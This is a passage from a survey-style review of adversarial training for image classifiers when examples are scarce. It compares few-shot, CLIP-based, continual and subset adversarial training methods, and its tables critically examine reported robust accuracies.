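| 0.01 | 31.9% | 32.9% |

Episodes raise clean accuracy by nearly 15 points, but they raise accuracy under attack by only one point at a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255. They also raised clean accuracy by 17 points without adversarial training. Much of the benefit in this experiment is therefore better recognition of unperturbed images, and stronger attacks remove most of it.

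### Is ordinary adversarial training enough?

Subramanya and Pirsiavash argue that meta-learning is unnecessary. Their method adds two improvements to robust transfer. It uses weight averaging, which replaces the feature extractor's final weights with a running average over training, and it places the novel classes among the features in a different way.

A single photograph may be untypical of its class, so its features are a poor estimate of the class average. To correct for this, the method looks up the m base classes whose average features lie closest to the features z of the new image, and averages them all:

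$$\mu = \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(z + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mu_i\Big)$$

Here μ₁ to μ_m are the averages of those base classes. With m = 2, the setting that worked best, the new image contributes a third of the estimate. If a novel class has several images, the method makes an estimate from each and averages them. It then assigns a test image to the class whose average points in the most similar direction. The best estimate in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues also moves the sample mean towards prior knowledge. In this method, that knowledge comes from similar base classes.

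On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet with an 18-layer network, adversarial querying had a robust accuracy of 32.2%. Plain robust transfer with a linear classifier had 28.0%. Weight averaging raised that to 30.6%, and the new classifier without weight averaging had 30.4%. Only using the new classifier and weight averaging together beat adversarial querying, with 33.4%. Weight averaging might help adversarial querying too, so this is weak evidence that one way of training on the base classes is better, but it does show that ordinary adversarial training comes close to adversarial querying.

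On CIFAR-FS with five images per class, the new classifier had 39.1% robust accuracy, against 34.2% for adversarial querying with the same network. But Goldblum and colleagues had reported 44.8% for adversarial querying with R2-D2, so the version it beat was again weaker than the original. With two much deeper networks on Mini-ImageNet, adversarial querying had robust accuracy below 18%, while plain transfer with weight averaging had 27% to 28%. Subramanya and Pirsiavash found meta-learning with adversarial training hard to scale up.

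A third group trains in the ordinary way but changes what the features must encode. In 2022, Dong, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, added three components to ordinary adversarial training on the base classes:

- An extra classifier learns to tell from the features whether an image is clean or perturbed, which pushes the network to record the perturbation instead of ignoring it.
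- Images whose loss rises most under attack, or that the attack defeats in the fewest steps, count for more in training.
- A small additional network, the purifier, learns to turn the features of a perturbed image back into those of the clean one.

Together the components raised robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 29.1% to 35.2% with one image per class, and from 47.4% to 50.7% with five. Adversarial querying with the same 12-layer network reached 20.5% and 30.8%. With five images per class, about 17 points of the full method's 20-point lead over adversarial querying therefore came from ordinary adversarial training.

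The three studies can be compared directly on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet because all used 20 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The last two columns show results for ordinary adversarial training without weight averaging or special components.

| Study | Network | Adversarial querying, clean | Adversarial querying, robust | Robust transfer, clean | Robust transfer, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | R2-D2's own | 57.9% | 31.5% | 39.1% | 25.3% |
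| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet18 | 59.3% | 32.2% | 59.3% | 28.0% |
| Dong, Wang and colleagues | ResNet12 | 64.5% | 30.8% | 60.7% | 47.4% |

The results for adversarial querying agree closely, but those for robust transfer range from 25% to 47%. The low clean accuracy in the first row suggests a badly trained network, which would explain why Goldblum and colleagues found transfer so much worse. The last two rows have nearly equal clean accuracies, but the attack removes 31 points in one study and only 13 in the other. The studies used different networks and final classifiers, but these differences seem unlikely to cause such a large gap. Differences in how the attack was run may contribute. Robust accuracies in this literature are safest to compare within a single study.

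The cleanest such comparison is in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (2024), by Dong, Koniusz and colleagues. Dong is also the first author of the paper in the last row of the table. They trained the same networks in two ways on CIFAR-FS and tested them with AutoAttack. The similarity learner trained in episodes, and the class learner on all the base classes at once. Both used a loss like the one in TRADES.

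| Network | Training | 1-shot, clean | 1-shot, robust | 5-shot, clean | 5-shot, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | In episodes | 50.0% | 30.9% | 68.6% | 45.7% |
| ResNet18 | All base classes at once | 47.4% | 32.2% | 66.2% | 48.8% |
| ResNet34 | In episodes | 52.2% | 34.0% | 72.4% | 49.9% |
| ResNet34 | All base classes at once | 50.1% | 36.7% | 69.9% | 53.6% |

Training in episodes gives 2 to 3 points more clean accuracy than ordinary training, but 1 to 4 points less robust accuracy. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, where the advantage of episodes shrank as the budget grew. The best-controlled evidence on robustness therefore supports Subramanya and Pirsiavash's view that a network does not need to learn from few-shot tasks to be robust on them.

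### Combining the two ways of training

Dong, Koniusz and colleagues then argue for combining the two learners. A similarity learner only has to separate a few classes in each episode, so it can scatter the images of one class over several clusters. If one of these clusters overlaps another class, small perturbations can push an image across the boundary. A class learner has to separate all the base classes at once, and its classes are more compact.

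Their method trains one network of each kind on the same images and keeps a third set of weights, θ_u, as a running average of the other two:

$$\theta_u \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_u + (1-\beta)\big[\gamma\,\theta_s + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_c\big]$$

Here θ_s and θ_c are the weights of the similarity learner and the class learner, β is 0.99, and γ is 0.5, so both learners have equal influence. From the fortieth pass on, the averaged weights are copied back into both networks after every ten updates to keep them from drifting apart. At test time, the averaged network computes the features, and a new linear classifier is trained on the K clean images.

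Two other parts of the method help the learners progress at a similar pace. Attacks on both learners start from a shared perturbation for each class, which already disturbs both learners' features. The method also lowers the learning rate of whichever learner is more robust.

On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, a class learner alone had 45.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Combining it with a similarity learner raised this to 53.1%, and the full method reached 58.8%. Combining two class learners gave 51.2%, and two similarity learners gave 46.3%, so the gain doesn't come only from having twice as many weights. On 1-shot Mini-ImageNet, the full method reached 33.7% under AutoAttack, compared with the 20% from always giving the same answer.

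### Models pretrained on images and text

A network can also use knowledge learned from far larger datasets. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from pairs of images and captions. One part turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its list with the list for a phrase describing each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and picks the class with the most similar list. This zero-shot classification needs no labelled images of the classes. But CLIP's training did not include adversarial examples, and small perturbations easily fool it.

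Several methods are designed to make CLIP robust with at most 16 labelled images per class. Some learn a prompt, a set of numbers that replaces words such as "a photo of a", and leave the rest of the model unchanged. APT learns text prompts by adversarial training. FAP (few-shot adversarial prompt learning, 2024) learns prompts for both the image and text parts of the model, with a loss that balances features of clean and perturbed images.

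*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) reports that these prompt methods sometimes have lower clean accuracy than unadapted CLIP, in a comparison on eight datasets with 16 images per class. The results for the prompt methods come from another paper, so the training conditions may differ in some details.

The unadapted model does better with no labelled images, so a shortage of information about the classes cannot explain this result. Adapting to the perturbed images must have damaged something the model already had. But the small number of images may not be the cause. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8 points even on the full CIFAR-10, so some loss would be normal with any number of images. Isolating the effect of scarcity would require running the same prompt methods with thousands of images per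 class.

The alternative that Ghiasvand and colleagues propose, AdvCLIP-LoRA, changes CLIP's weights instead of its prompts. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows. If W₀ is 768 by 768 and r is 2, training adjusts 3,072 numbers instead of about 590,000. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the original CLIP. Each round of training moves the perturbation one step to raise the loss, then adjusts A and B to lower it.

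In the 16-image comparison, AdvCLIP-LoRA had higher clean accuracy than the robust prompt methods. It also withstood FGSM and PGD attacks much better than ordinary LoRA. Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the training loss. The proof assumes that the loss has a single peak as a function of the perturbation, which may not hold for neural networks. It also covers only the training loss, so it does not bound how much robustness the model loses on new images.

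Sixteen images per class can still add up to a large training set. ImageNet, one of the eight datasets, has 1,000 classes, so 16 images per class make 16,000 images. If resisting perturbations requires the same changes to the features for many classes, the model can learn those changes from all 16,000. Results for CLIP on datasets with many classes are therefore a poor guide to what happens with only five classes of 16 images each.

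### Missing features or a misplaced boundary?

Having only a few images per class might lower robust accuracy in two ways. The network might have too few images to learn features that survive an attack, or it might already have such features but too few images to place the boundary between the new classes correctly.

A network that lacks robust features cannot learn them from a handful of images. When Goldblum and colleagues adapted an ordinary MAML network to perturbed images of the novel classes, it reached 1.55% robust accuracy. The same network trained by adversarial querying on the base classes reached 23.1% after adapting to clean images and 23.3% after adapting to perturbed ones. Subramanya and Pirsiavash also found no benefit from perturbed novel images. With one image per class, their linear classifier had 19.6% robust accuracy when trained on clean images and 18.8% to 19.0% when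 trained on perturbed ones.

Adapting fewer weights also works better. When Goldblum and colleagues adapted only the last layer of MAML, robust accuracy rose from 23.1% to 25.2% and clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1%. Updating the feature extractor on five images per class seems to hurt accuracy more than it helps.

But robustness also depends on where the classifier puts the boundary between classes, so good features are not enough. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested an existing method that generates many artificial clean examples of each novel class in feature space and fits a classifier to them. They compared it with their own classifier, using five images per class and the same frozen features for both. The existing method had almost the same clean accuracy (59.8% compared with 61.3%) but much lower robust accuracy (19.5% compared with 33.4%). Because the features were identical, the 14-point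 difference in robust accuracy comes entirely from where the two classifiers put the boundary.

The share of correct answers that an attack overturns roughly indicates how much each cause contributes. On Mini-ImageNet, adversarial querying with R2-D2 loses 46% of its correct answers with either one or five images per class. The final classifier of Subramanya and Pirsiavash loses 52% with one image and 45% with five. These shares are close to the 48% lost by the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had plentiful training data, with 5,000 images per class. The network in *Bilateral Adversarial Training* lost 66% with 500 images per class and no base classes to learn from.

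These shares are only a rough guide, because the datasets and the number of classes differ and some correct answers in a five-class task are lucky guesses. They suggest that a network trained from scratch on few images is worse at recognising objects and easier to fool on the objects it does recognise. Robust features from base classes seem to remove most of this vulnerability. The remaining problem is mainly the difficulty of recognising a new class from one or five photographs, which ordinary few-shot learning also has to a lesser degree.

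This agrees with Kumano's theory for Gaussian problems, in which adversarial training on related problems helps with a new one, but robust classification still takes more examples than ordinary classification. An experiment on photographs could separate the two causes more cleanly. Mini-ImageNet has 600 images of each novel class, so one could freeze a robust feature extractor and fit the final classifier to 1, 5, 50 and 500 images per class. The main obstacle would have been the boundary if robust accuracy kept rising with more images, or the features if it soon levelled off.

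How well robust features transfer depends on the data they were learned from. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues trained their combined method on base classes from either CIFAR-FS or Mini-ImageNet, then tested it on novel classes from both, with five images per class. On CIFAR-FS, AutoAttack turned 22% of correct answers into wrong ones, whichever dataset was used for training. On Mini-ImageNet, it did so for 27% after training on the same dataset and 38% after training on CIFAR-FS, whose images are much smaller. Switching to the other dataset for training lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points in both cases, so a network can remain resistant to perturbations on unfamiliar images while becoming worse at recognising them.

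## What happens when the defender has only a few examples of a new attack?

To test a defender that has plenty of clean images but only a few examples of each new attack, researchers introduce the attacks one at a time. At each stage, the defender receives K stored adversarial images per class and updates the network. Researchers then measure accuracy on unperturbed images and on test images from every attack so far. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, call this few-shot continual adversarial training. The two main difficulties they see are generalising from so few adversarial examples and not forgetting how to resist earlier attacks.

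### Overfitting and forgetting

With ten classes and K = 10, the defender trains on the same 100 perturbed pictures in every pass. The network can lower its loss by memorising those pictures without learning to handle the attack on any others. This overfitting would show up immediately after the update as low accuracy on new test images from the newest attack.

Forgetting happens because the network uses the same weights against every attack. The loss on the newest examples doesn't penalise mistakes on older attacks, so training can undo the network's protection against them. When forgetting is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Accuracy would then be good on the newest attack but fall on earlier attacks with each stage of training.

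Measuring accuracy on each attack after each stage would separate the two causes. Most published tables instead give accuracies after the last stage or an average over all attacks so far, and these figures combine the effects of both causes.

### Continual Adversarial Defense

Continual Adversarial Defense (CAD), the method tested with K = 10 on CIFAR-10, has a separate component for each cause. In its 2025 version it works like this:

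1. The first attack is PGD, for which the defender can use the whole training set. While training on it, the network reserves parts of its feature space for "virtual classes", which are placeholders filled with artificial examples. This packs the real classes more tightly and leaves room for images from later attacks.
2. The defender freezes the feature extractor. Later stages adjust only the classifier on top of it.
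3. When a new attack arrives, the classifier trains for four passes on the few stored images. It also trains on prototypes from earlier stages, which keep the old class boundaries in place.
4. A small additional network computes, for each incoming image, how much weight to give the original unprotected network and how much to give the defence model.

A prototype is the average feature vector of one class under one attack. If φ(x) stands for the features of an image x, the prototype and the training loss are

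$$p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\varphi(x_k), \qquad L = L_{\text{new}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{prototypes}}$$

The defender therefore keeps ten short lists of numbers per attack on CIFAR-10, about 25 kilobytes, and can discard the images.

CAD's inventors removed one component at a time in a test with four attacks. After PGD came the CW attack, then EAD, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, and finally an attack that alters a single pixel. Each figure is the average accuracy over all attacks up to that stage:

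| Version | After CW | After EAD | After the one-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.9% | 86.6% | 85.3% |
| Without reserved space | 82.4% | 76.1% | 71.8% |
| Without prototypes | 89.5% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The reserved space is meant to reduce overfitting to the few images, and the prototypes are meant to prevent forgetting. The timing of the performance drops fits this. Removing the reserved space lowers performance by 7.5 points at the first small update, while removing the prototypes lowers it by only 0.4. The prototypes become important one stage later, when there is more to forget.

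However, the averages don't show which attacks the network got worse at. Without reserved space, the update for CW might have failed on new CW images or damaged the defence against PGD. Repeating the ablation with thousands of images per attack would help distinguish these possibilities. If the reserved space helps only by reducing overfitting, removing it should do very little harm with that many images.

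The number of stored images per class made little difference. After the same four attacks, average accuracy was 83.4% with one image per class, 84.6% with five, 85.3% with ten and 85.5% with fifteen. Most of the defence may already be in place before the first scarce examples arrive, because the feature extractor is frozen and the first stage uses the whole training set. The comparison starts at one image per class, so it does not show how well the network would have done with no examples of the later attacks.

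A second version of CAD has no limit on stored examples and trains a separate defence model for each attack, so it cannot run short of examples or forget earlier attacks. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy on each new attack just after adaptation averaged only 0.9 points higher than the ten-shot version's. The eight new attacks in this test all limit the change to each pixel, as PGD does, and most are variants of the same gradient method. When a new attack closely resembles one that the network already resists, ten examples per class seem to work about as well as an abundant supply.

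The two versions are much further apart on CIFAR-10, in a test with nine attacks that limit the perturbation in four different ways. After the last stage, average accuracy was 78.2% for the ten-shot version and 95.2% for the unlimited one. This average includes the earlier attacks, so the 17-point gap could come from forgetting, from having too few examples of unfamiliar attacks, or from both. Updating a plain network without CAD's components did cause forgetting. By the last stage, that network misclassified more than half of the test images perturbed with PGD or CW, the first and fourth attacks in the sequence.

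CAD also beats several adversarially trained networks by a wide margin. On ImageNet-100, TRADES was 46% to 50% accurate on the nine attacks, while CAD was 82% to 84% accurate. But TRADES and the other defences in that comparison are static. They do not receive the ten-shot examples, and their training is not limited to ten images per class. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of adapting to each attack when the attacker doesn't know the defence. It provides little evidence about how well adversarial training works with few examples.

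When the attacker knew the whole system and recomputed the test images against it, CAD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52% to 55% across four attacks, compared with 34% to 36% for ordinary adversarial training. CAD had unlimited examples in this experiment and could also adjust its feature extractor, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist a recomputed attack if it had only ten examples per class.

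### Adversarial training on the few examples themselves

*Robustness Under Data Scarcity* comes closer to testing adversarial training under scarcity. Its own method, FS-CAT, has three components:

- During pretraining, an extra loss pushes unperturbed images away from the boundaries between classes, which leaves a margin for perturbed ones.
- For each earlier attack, the defender stores a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds that describes where the perturbed images lay in feature space. Artificial features drawn from it replace the old images in later training.
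- A further loss balances the updates so that no single attack dominates them.

The first component resembles CAD's reserved space, and the second resembles CAD's prototypes. Unlike a single average, a mixture can represent a class whose images form several clusters. The supplement to *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* compares replayed features with those of ten real adversarial images per class. For PGD, the distance between them was 0.92 with a mixture and 1.55 with a single Gaussian.

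One of the baselines, SSEAT, comes from *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024). It trains on one attack at a time and replays up to 1,000 stored images from earlier stages. It ranks images by how much the network's predictions vary when the images are recoloured, sheared or partly covered, and keeps a range from the most stable to the least. It also penalises the network for departing from its previous version's predictions. In its original tests, SSEAT received 100 images per class from each attack, ten times as many as in the few-shot tests.

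Another baseline is PGD-based adversarial training. In an earlier paper, the same research group fine-tuned such baselines on each attack in turn, with a penalty to limit forgetting, and it probably did so here too. If so, these baselines have to learn from the scarce examples, unlike the baselines in the comparison with CAD.

The supplement reports the following accuracies on ImageNet after training on five attacks:

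| Classes with examples of each attack | Method | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | PGD-based training | 29.2% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| All 1,000 | SSEAT | 36.3% | 30.2% | 25.9% | 51.1% |
| All 1,000 | FS-CAT | 41.1% | 34.8% | 30.5% | 62.2% |
| 10 at random | PGD-based training | 21.5% | 16.8% | 13.9% | 37.2% |
| 10 at random | SSEAT | 28.3% | 22.2% | 18.9% | 42.0% |
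| 10 at random | FS-CAT | 38.4% | 30.7% | 25.8% | 58.6% |
| 10 at random, 0 to 10 images each | PGD-based training | 17.4% | 12.6% | 10.9% | 34.2% |
| 10 at random, 0 to 10 images each | SSEAT | 24.2% | 18.3% | 15.1% | 38.9% |
| 10 at random, 0 to 10 images each | FS-CAT | 33.3% | 26.6% | 22.4% | 53.2% |

The supplement doesn't give the number of images per class for the first two settings. It gives ten wherever it states a fixed number, so ten is likely here too. In that case, the three settings have about 10,000, 100 and 50 images per attack. The first setting also used a different order of attacks, with PGD last, which may have raised accuracy on PGD.

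Under these assumptions, cutting the examples to a hundredth lowers the accuracy of PGD-based training against PGD by 7 points, and halving the remainder lowers it by another 4. Accuracy on clean images also falls, from 47% to 34%, even though such images were plentiful in pretraining. The fine-tuning must therefore be damaging features or class boundaries that the network had already learned.

The network also becomes easier to fool on the images it still recognises. PGD overturns 49% of its correct answers in the first setting, 55% in the second and 63% in the third. For FS-CAT the shares are 44%, 48% and 50%, so its components seem to partly prevent this effect.

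In a further comparison, SSEAT received the same pretraining as FS-CAT. Its accuracy against PGD was then 31.6%, close to FS-CAT's 33.5%, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was still 53.1%, compared with 64.5% for FS-CAT. The components that FS-CAT uses after pretraining, which its inventors credit with reducing forgetting, therefore improve accuracy on unperturbed images much more than accuracy against PGD.

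PGD-based training does much better on 10-shot CIFAR-10:

| Method | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-based training | 63.5% | 67.7% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 59.8% | 72.6% |
| SSEAT | 60.0% | 63.7% | 65.9% | 64.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| FS-CAT | 74.9% | 73.9% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 71.2% | 78.1% |

DeepFool, like CW, searches for a small change that crosses a class boundary. PGD-based training does better than SSEAT against FGSM and PGD but worse against the other three attacks. The failure therefore varies by attack, and a method designed to prevent forgetting doesn't always help. On 10-shot CIFAR-100, though, SSEAT is more accurate against PGD, with 45.2% compared with 41.8% for PGD-based training.

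The supplement also contains a test with ten attacks on ImageNet, again with ten images per class. Five of them are the attacks from the shorter sequence, so accuracy on those five shows what the additional attacks did:

| Method | Average over the five shared attacks, five-attack sequence | Same five attacks, ten-attack sequence |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-based training | 24.2% | 21.8% |
| SSEAT | 30.6% | 21.9% |
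| FS-CAT | 35.1% | 26.8% |

In the longer sequence, the network receives twice as many adversarial examples in total and the same number for each attack that appears in both sequences, but it resists those shared attacks less well. This would be expected if the network forgets, or if learning to resist one attack interferes with resisting another, but not if the only problem were a shortage of examples. SSEAT also loses nearly all of its advantage over PGD-based training, perhaps because its limited store of old images has to cover more attacks. The order of the attacks also differs between the two tests, so the comparison is less exact.

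### Signs that the test images were stored

The researchers do not say in the supplement whether they recomputed the test attacks against each finished network. Several results suggest that they did not, at least on CIFAR-10. Their network reached 67.7% accuracy under PGD after PGD-based training with ten images per class from each attack, while Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% with PGD training on the full dataset and a recomputed attack. So few stored examples are unlikely to have made the network more robust than 50,000 images with fresh perturbations would.

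The order of the attacks by strength also isn't what we would expect if they had been recomputed, though this alone doesn't prove that they weren't. PGD takes several steps, so it should normally do more damage than FGSM, but the CIFAR-10 network resists PGD better. In the ten-attack test on ImageNet, SSEAT does slightly better against AutoAttack (21.4%) than against FGSM (21.0%). The five-attack ImageNet results may be more reliable because they have the expected order, with AutoAttack the most harmful of the three.

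One set of results in the supplement can't be used as evidence about scarcity, because nearly all of it also appears in an earlier paper from the same group that trains on plentiful data. The results compare PGD attacks of two sizes on ImageNet and list higher accuracy under the larger attack. PGD-based training, for example, has 52.3% accuracy against 50 steps at 16/255 but only 25.8% against 50 steps at 8/255. The earlier paper, *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025), lists the two columns in the opposite order, so accuracy is lower under the larger attack, as expected. Apart from that order, six of the seven rows match exactly, and the cause is unclear, since the matches include the row for each paper's own method and the two methods are different.

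SSEAT's original tests used stored images. The researchers applied each attack to the test images in advance and saved the results for a final test against an attacker without access to the network. Accuracy against 20-step PGD fell only from 78.4% to 76.7% when the perturbation budget rose from 8/255 to 32/255. An attack that searched for weak points in the network under test would have reduced accuracy far more.

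The same paper varied the number of stored examples, apparently per class:

| Stored examples | FGSM | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.5% | 75.4% | 81.5% |
| 500 | 86.3% | 88.0% | 79.7% |
| 1,000 | 92.8% | 92.1% | 78.8% |

More examples help a great deal here, but with 500 or more the network classifies attacked images better than unperturbed ones. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the improvement in this table must partly reflect something other than robustness. The network may be learning to recognise the stored perturbations. An attack computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can contain information about that label, and a network trained on many such images could learn to use it. Recomputing the attack against the new network would probably remove this advantage.

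CAD's defence model is also much less accurate on clean images than on attacked ones. After four attacks, its average accuracy was 85.3% on attacked images but only 55.9% on clean images when it classified them without the original network. The additional network that weighs the two models raises accuracy on clean images to 95.8%. The system therefore depends on telling perturbed images from clean ones, which an attacker who knew about it could try to prevent.

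Stored tests also make it hard to say how new a "new attack" is. SSEAT had accuracies of 74% to 78% on five attacks it had trained on and 74% to 76% on five it had never seen, which were again mostly variants of the gradient method. Accuracy was on average only about one percentage point higher on the attacks it had trained on, so a test on such similar attacks can hardly measure the harm from having few examples of each.

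### Forgetting when examples are plentiful

Networks also forget earlier attacks even when examples are not scarce. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) found that simply fine-tuning a robust network on a new attack made it less robust to previous ones. They studied more than 100 combinations of attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

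They also prove a bound on the difference in a network's robustness to two attacks, based on how far each attack moves the network's logits, the class scores from which it computes probabilities. If neither attack can move the logits far, the network must perform about equally well against both. Penalising such movement during initial training and later fine-tuning makes the network less sensitive to perturbations. This improved robust accuracy and does not require a larger collection of old examples.

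Wang, Wang and Qian found forgetting with full training sets as well. In their ImageNet ablation, a plain network trained on five attacks in sequence ended with 58.1% accuracy on DeepFool, the last attack, and only 46% to 50% on the four earlier ones. Their method, DDeR, gives each attack a small router, which selects among shared modules, so that training on a new attack interferes less with what the network learned from earlier ones. It had 67% to 70% accuracy on all five attacks. Forgetting explains only part of this difference, because DDeR was also nearly 12 points more accurate on DeepFool, and the plain network had no training after DeepFool that could have made it forget that attack.

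With plentiful data, PGD-based training had 37.4% accuracy against PGD, and SSEAT had 57.4%. In the least severe few-shot setting, after training on the same five attacks, the figures were 23.8% and 30.2%. SSEAT's advantage shrinks from 20 points to 6, which suggests that replay helps less when there are few examples to replay. The comparison is rough because the training setups and the order of the attacks differ, and the test images in the plentiful-data experiment again seem to be stored ones. In that experiment, SSEAT's accuracy was 59.4% under AutoAttack and 61.0% without any attack.

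The CAD paper includes a cleaner test of forgetting, with unlimited examples and attacks recomputed against the network. It compares one network adapted from PGD to FGSM with a separate network for each attack. The shared network had 47.5% accuracy on PGD, the first attack, compared with 51.7% for the separate network. On FGSM, the second attack, it had 53.9%, compared with 55.8%. With the order reversed, the shared network was 1.6 points behind on the first attack and 3.1 points behind on the second. Between two closely related attacks, forgetting therefore reduces accuracy by a few points at most when examples are plentiful. The gap between CAD's ten-shot and unlimited versions after nine attacks was much larger, at 17 points, but those attacks were also far more varied.

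A network may mainly forget how to recognise ordinary images. In the original CIFAR-10 tests of SSEAT, a plain version without replay or the penalty on changed predictions scored 68% to 73% on five attacks, only 3 to 7 points below the full method. Its accuracy on clean images was 60.5%, compared with 81.9% for the full method. After its first stage, the plain version trains only on perturbed images, so nothing preserves its clean accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy in the few-shot ImageNet tests may have a similar cause, made worse by the scarcity of examples.

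The effect of a small store of old examples is easiest to see in a different problem, where new classes arrive instead of new attacks. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, gave networks the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time, with plenty of images of the current classes and a limited memory of earlier ones. They trained and tested against PGD:

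| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Memory of 200 images | 28.2% | 17.9% |
| Memory of 5,120 images | 61.9% | 27.3% |
| All classes together | 79.3% | 50.9% |

With 200 stored images, adversarial training made forgetting worse. Clean accuracy was 28.2% after adversarial training and 48.8% after ordinary training with the same memory. Mi and colleagues trace this to the gradient of the loss. For an image of a current class, training lowers the score of each old class in proportion to the probability the network gives it. An attack on the image raises the probabilities of wrong classes, including old ones, so training lowers the scores of those old classes more. This mechanism does not directly apply when the attacks change and the classes stay the same.

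Their second explanation is that the network overfits the few stored images, which distorts the gradients used to compute new perturbations of them and makes those perturbations less useful for training. They found that the gradients differed more from those of a network trained on all classes together when the memory held 200 images than when it held 5,120. A defender who has only collected attack examples computes no new perturbations, so this distortion cannot arise in the same way, but the network can still overfit the few examples.

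## Do classes with many perturbed examples protect classes with few?

A network uses the same features for all its classes, so adversarial training on some classes partly protects the others when those have plenty of clean images. A class with few images of any kind gets much less protection, and the common classes can even dominate training at its expense.

### Perturbing only some of the images

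Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, split a training set into two parts, A and B. In their method, Subset Adversarial Training, the attack runs only on images from A, and the network trains on both parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{(x,y)\in A}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in B} L(\theta, x, y)$$

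Their main experiments use all 5,000 images per class of CIFAR-10. They limit the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, such a perturbation changes each pixel value by about 2.3/255, so the attack is milder than the usual one, which allows changes of up to 8/255. They train with PGD-7 and test with AutoAttack.

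A network trained on perturbed pictures of cats and unperturbed pictures of the other nine classes had 37.8% robust accuracy on those nine classes. Ordinary training gives them almost no robust accuracy, and perturbing every class gives them about 72% on average. Perturbing only cats therefore gave the other classes about half as much robust accuracy as perturbing every class. Perturbing only cars gave the other classes just 17.1%.

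The results for individual classes show a further pattern. In this table, the two middle columns are averages over nine classes or nine training runs:

| Class | Robust accuracy of the other nine when only this class is perturbed | Robust accuracy of this class when only one other class is perturbed | Robust accuracy of this class when all are perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 38% | 7% | 41% |
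| Dog | 35% | 18% | 53% |
| Deer | 34% | 11% | 60% |
| Frog | 28% | 21% | 77% |
| Truck | 22% | 48% | 81% |
| Car | 17% | 55% | 85% |

The classes that protect others best tend to receive the least protection themselves. Cars keep about two thirds of their robustness when the network trains on perturbed examples of only one other class, but cats never get above 12%. Losch and colleagues found that the most useful classes to perturb are those for which an ordinary network's predictions are least certain. Visual similarity matters less; for example, perturbing cats gives trucks 53% robust accuracy, while perturbing cars gives them only 35%.

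Perturbed examples can protect other classes even when they come from a class that the classifier isn't meant to recognise. Losch and colleagues added an eleventh class of 2,500 rodent pictures to CIFAR-10 and perturbed only those, which made up less than 5% of the training data. Robust accuracy on the original ten classes was 33.3%.

Spreading the perturbations over all classes works better still. Perturbing the 5,000 cat pictures gave 39.0% robust accuracy over the whole test set. Perturbing the 5,000 images that were hardest for an ordinary network, whatever their class, gave 52.1%. Perturbing 25,000 images gave 66.3%, close to the 69.0% from perturbing all 50,000. Randomly chosen images worked about as well as the hardest, and the easiest worked much worse. Losch and colleagues suspect that the variety of the perturbed images matters more than how close they lie to a class boundary. On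 larger datasets, too, perturbing half the images recovered most of the robustness. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) reports comparable robustness from perturbing only the images on which a simple attack succeeds, with training 2 to 3.5 times faster.

Protection between classes weakens as the budget grows. When Losch and colleagues perturbed only the hardest tenth of the images at the usual 8/255 pixel limit, robust accuracy fell to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Perturbing a random tenth did not cause this collapse. Using more and smaller attack steps on the hardest images helped but did not fully prevent it.

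*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports that removing hard images partway through adversarial training improves robustness. Its experiments used a small CIFAR-10 subset in which half the images were hard, and the network trained on perturbed versions of all of them. Losch and colleagues kept every remaining image in training as a clean example, so their network could still learn the classes from tens of thousands of clean images.

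### When a class has few images of any kind

In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) kept 5,000 images in each of five CIFAR-10 classes and only 50 in each of the other five. They attacked every training image at 8/255, so rare classes had as many fresh perturbations per image as common ones.

Clean accuracy on the common classes was about twice that on the rare classes after ordinary training, but 16 times as high after adversarial training, which left three of the five rare classes at 0%. Accuracy fell from about 40% to 0% on frogs and from about 60% to 0% on trucks. Both networks learned from the same 50 original photographs of frogs and 50 of trucks, so a lack of information in the photographs cannot explain the difference.

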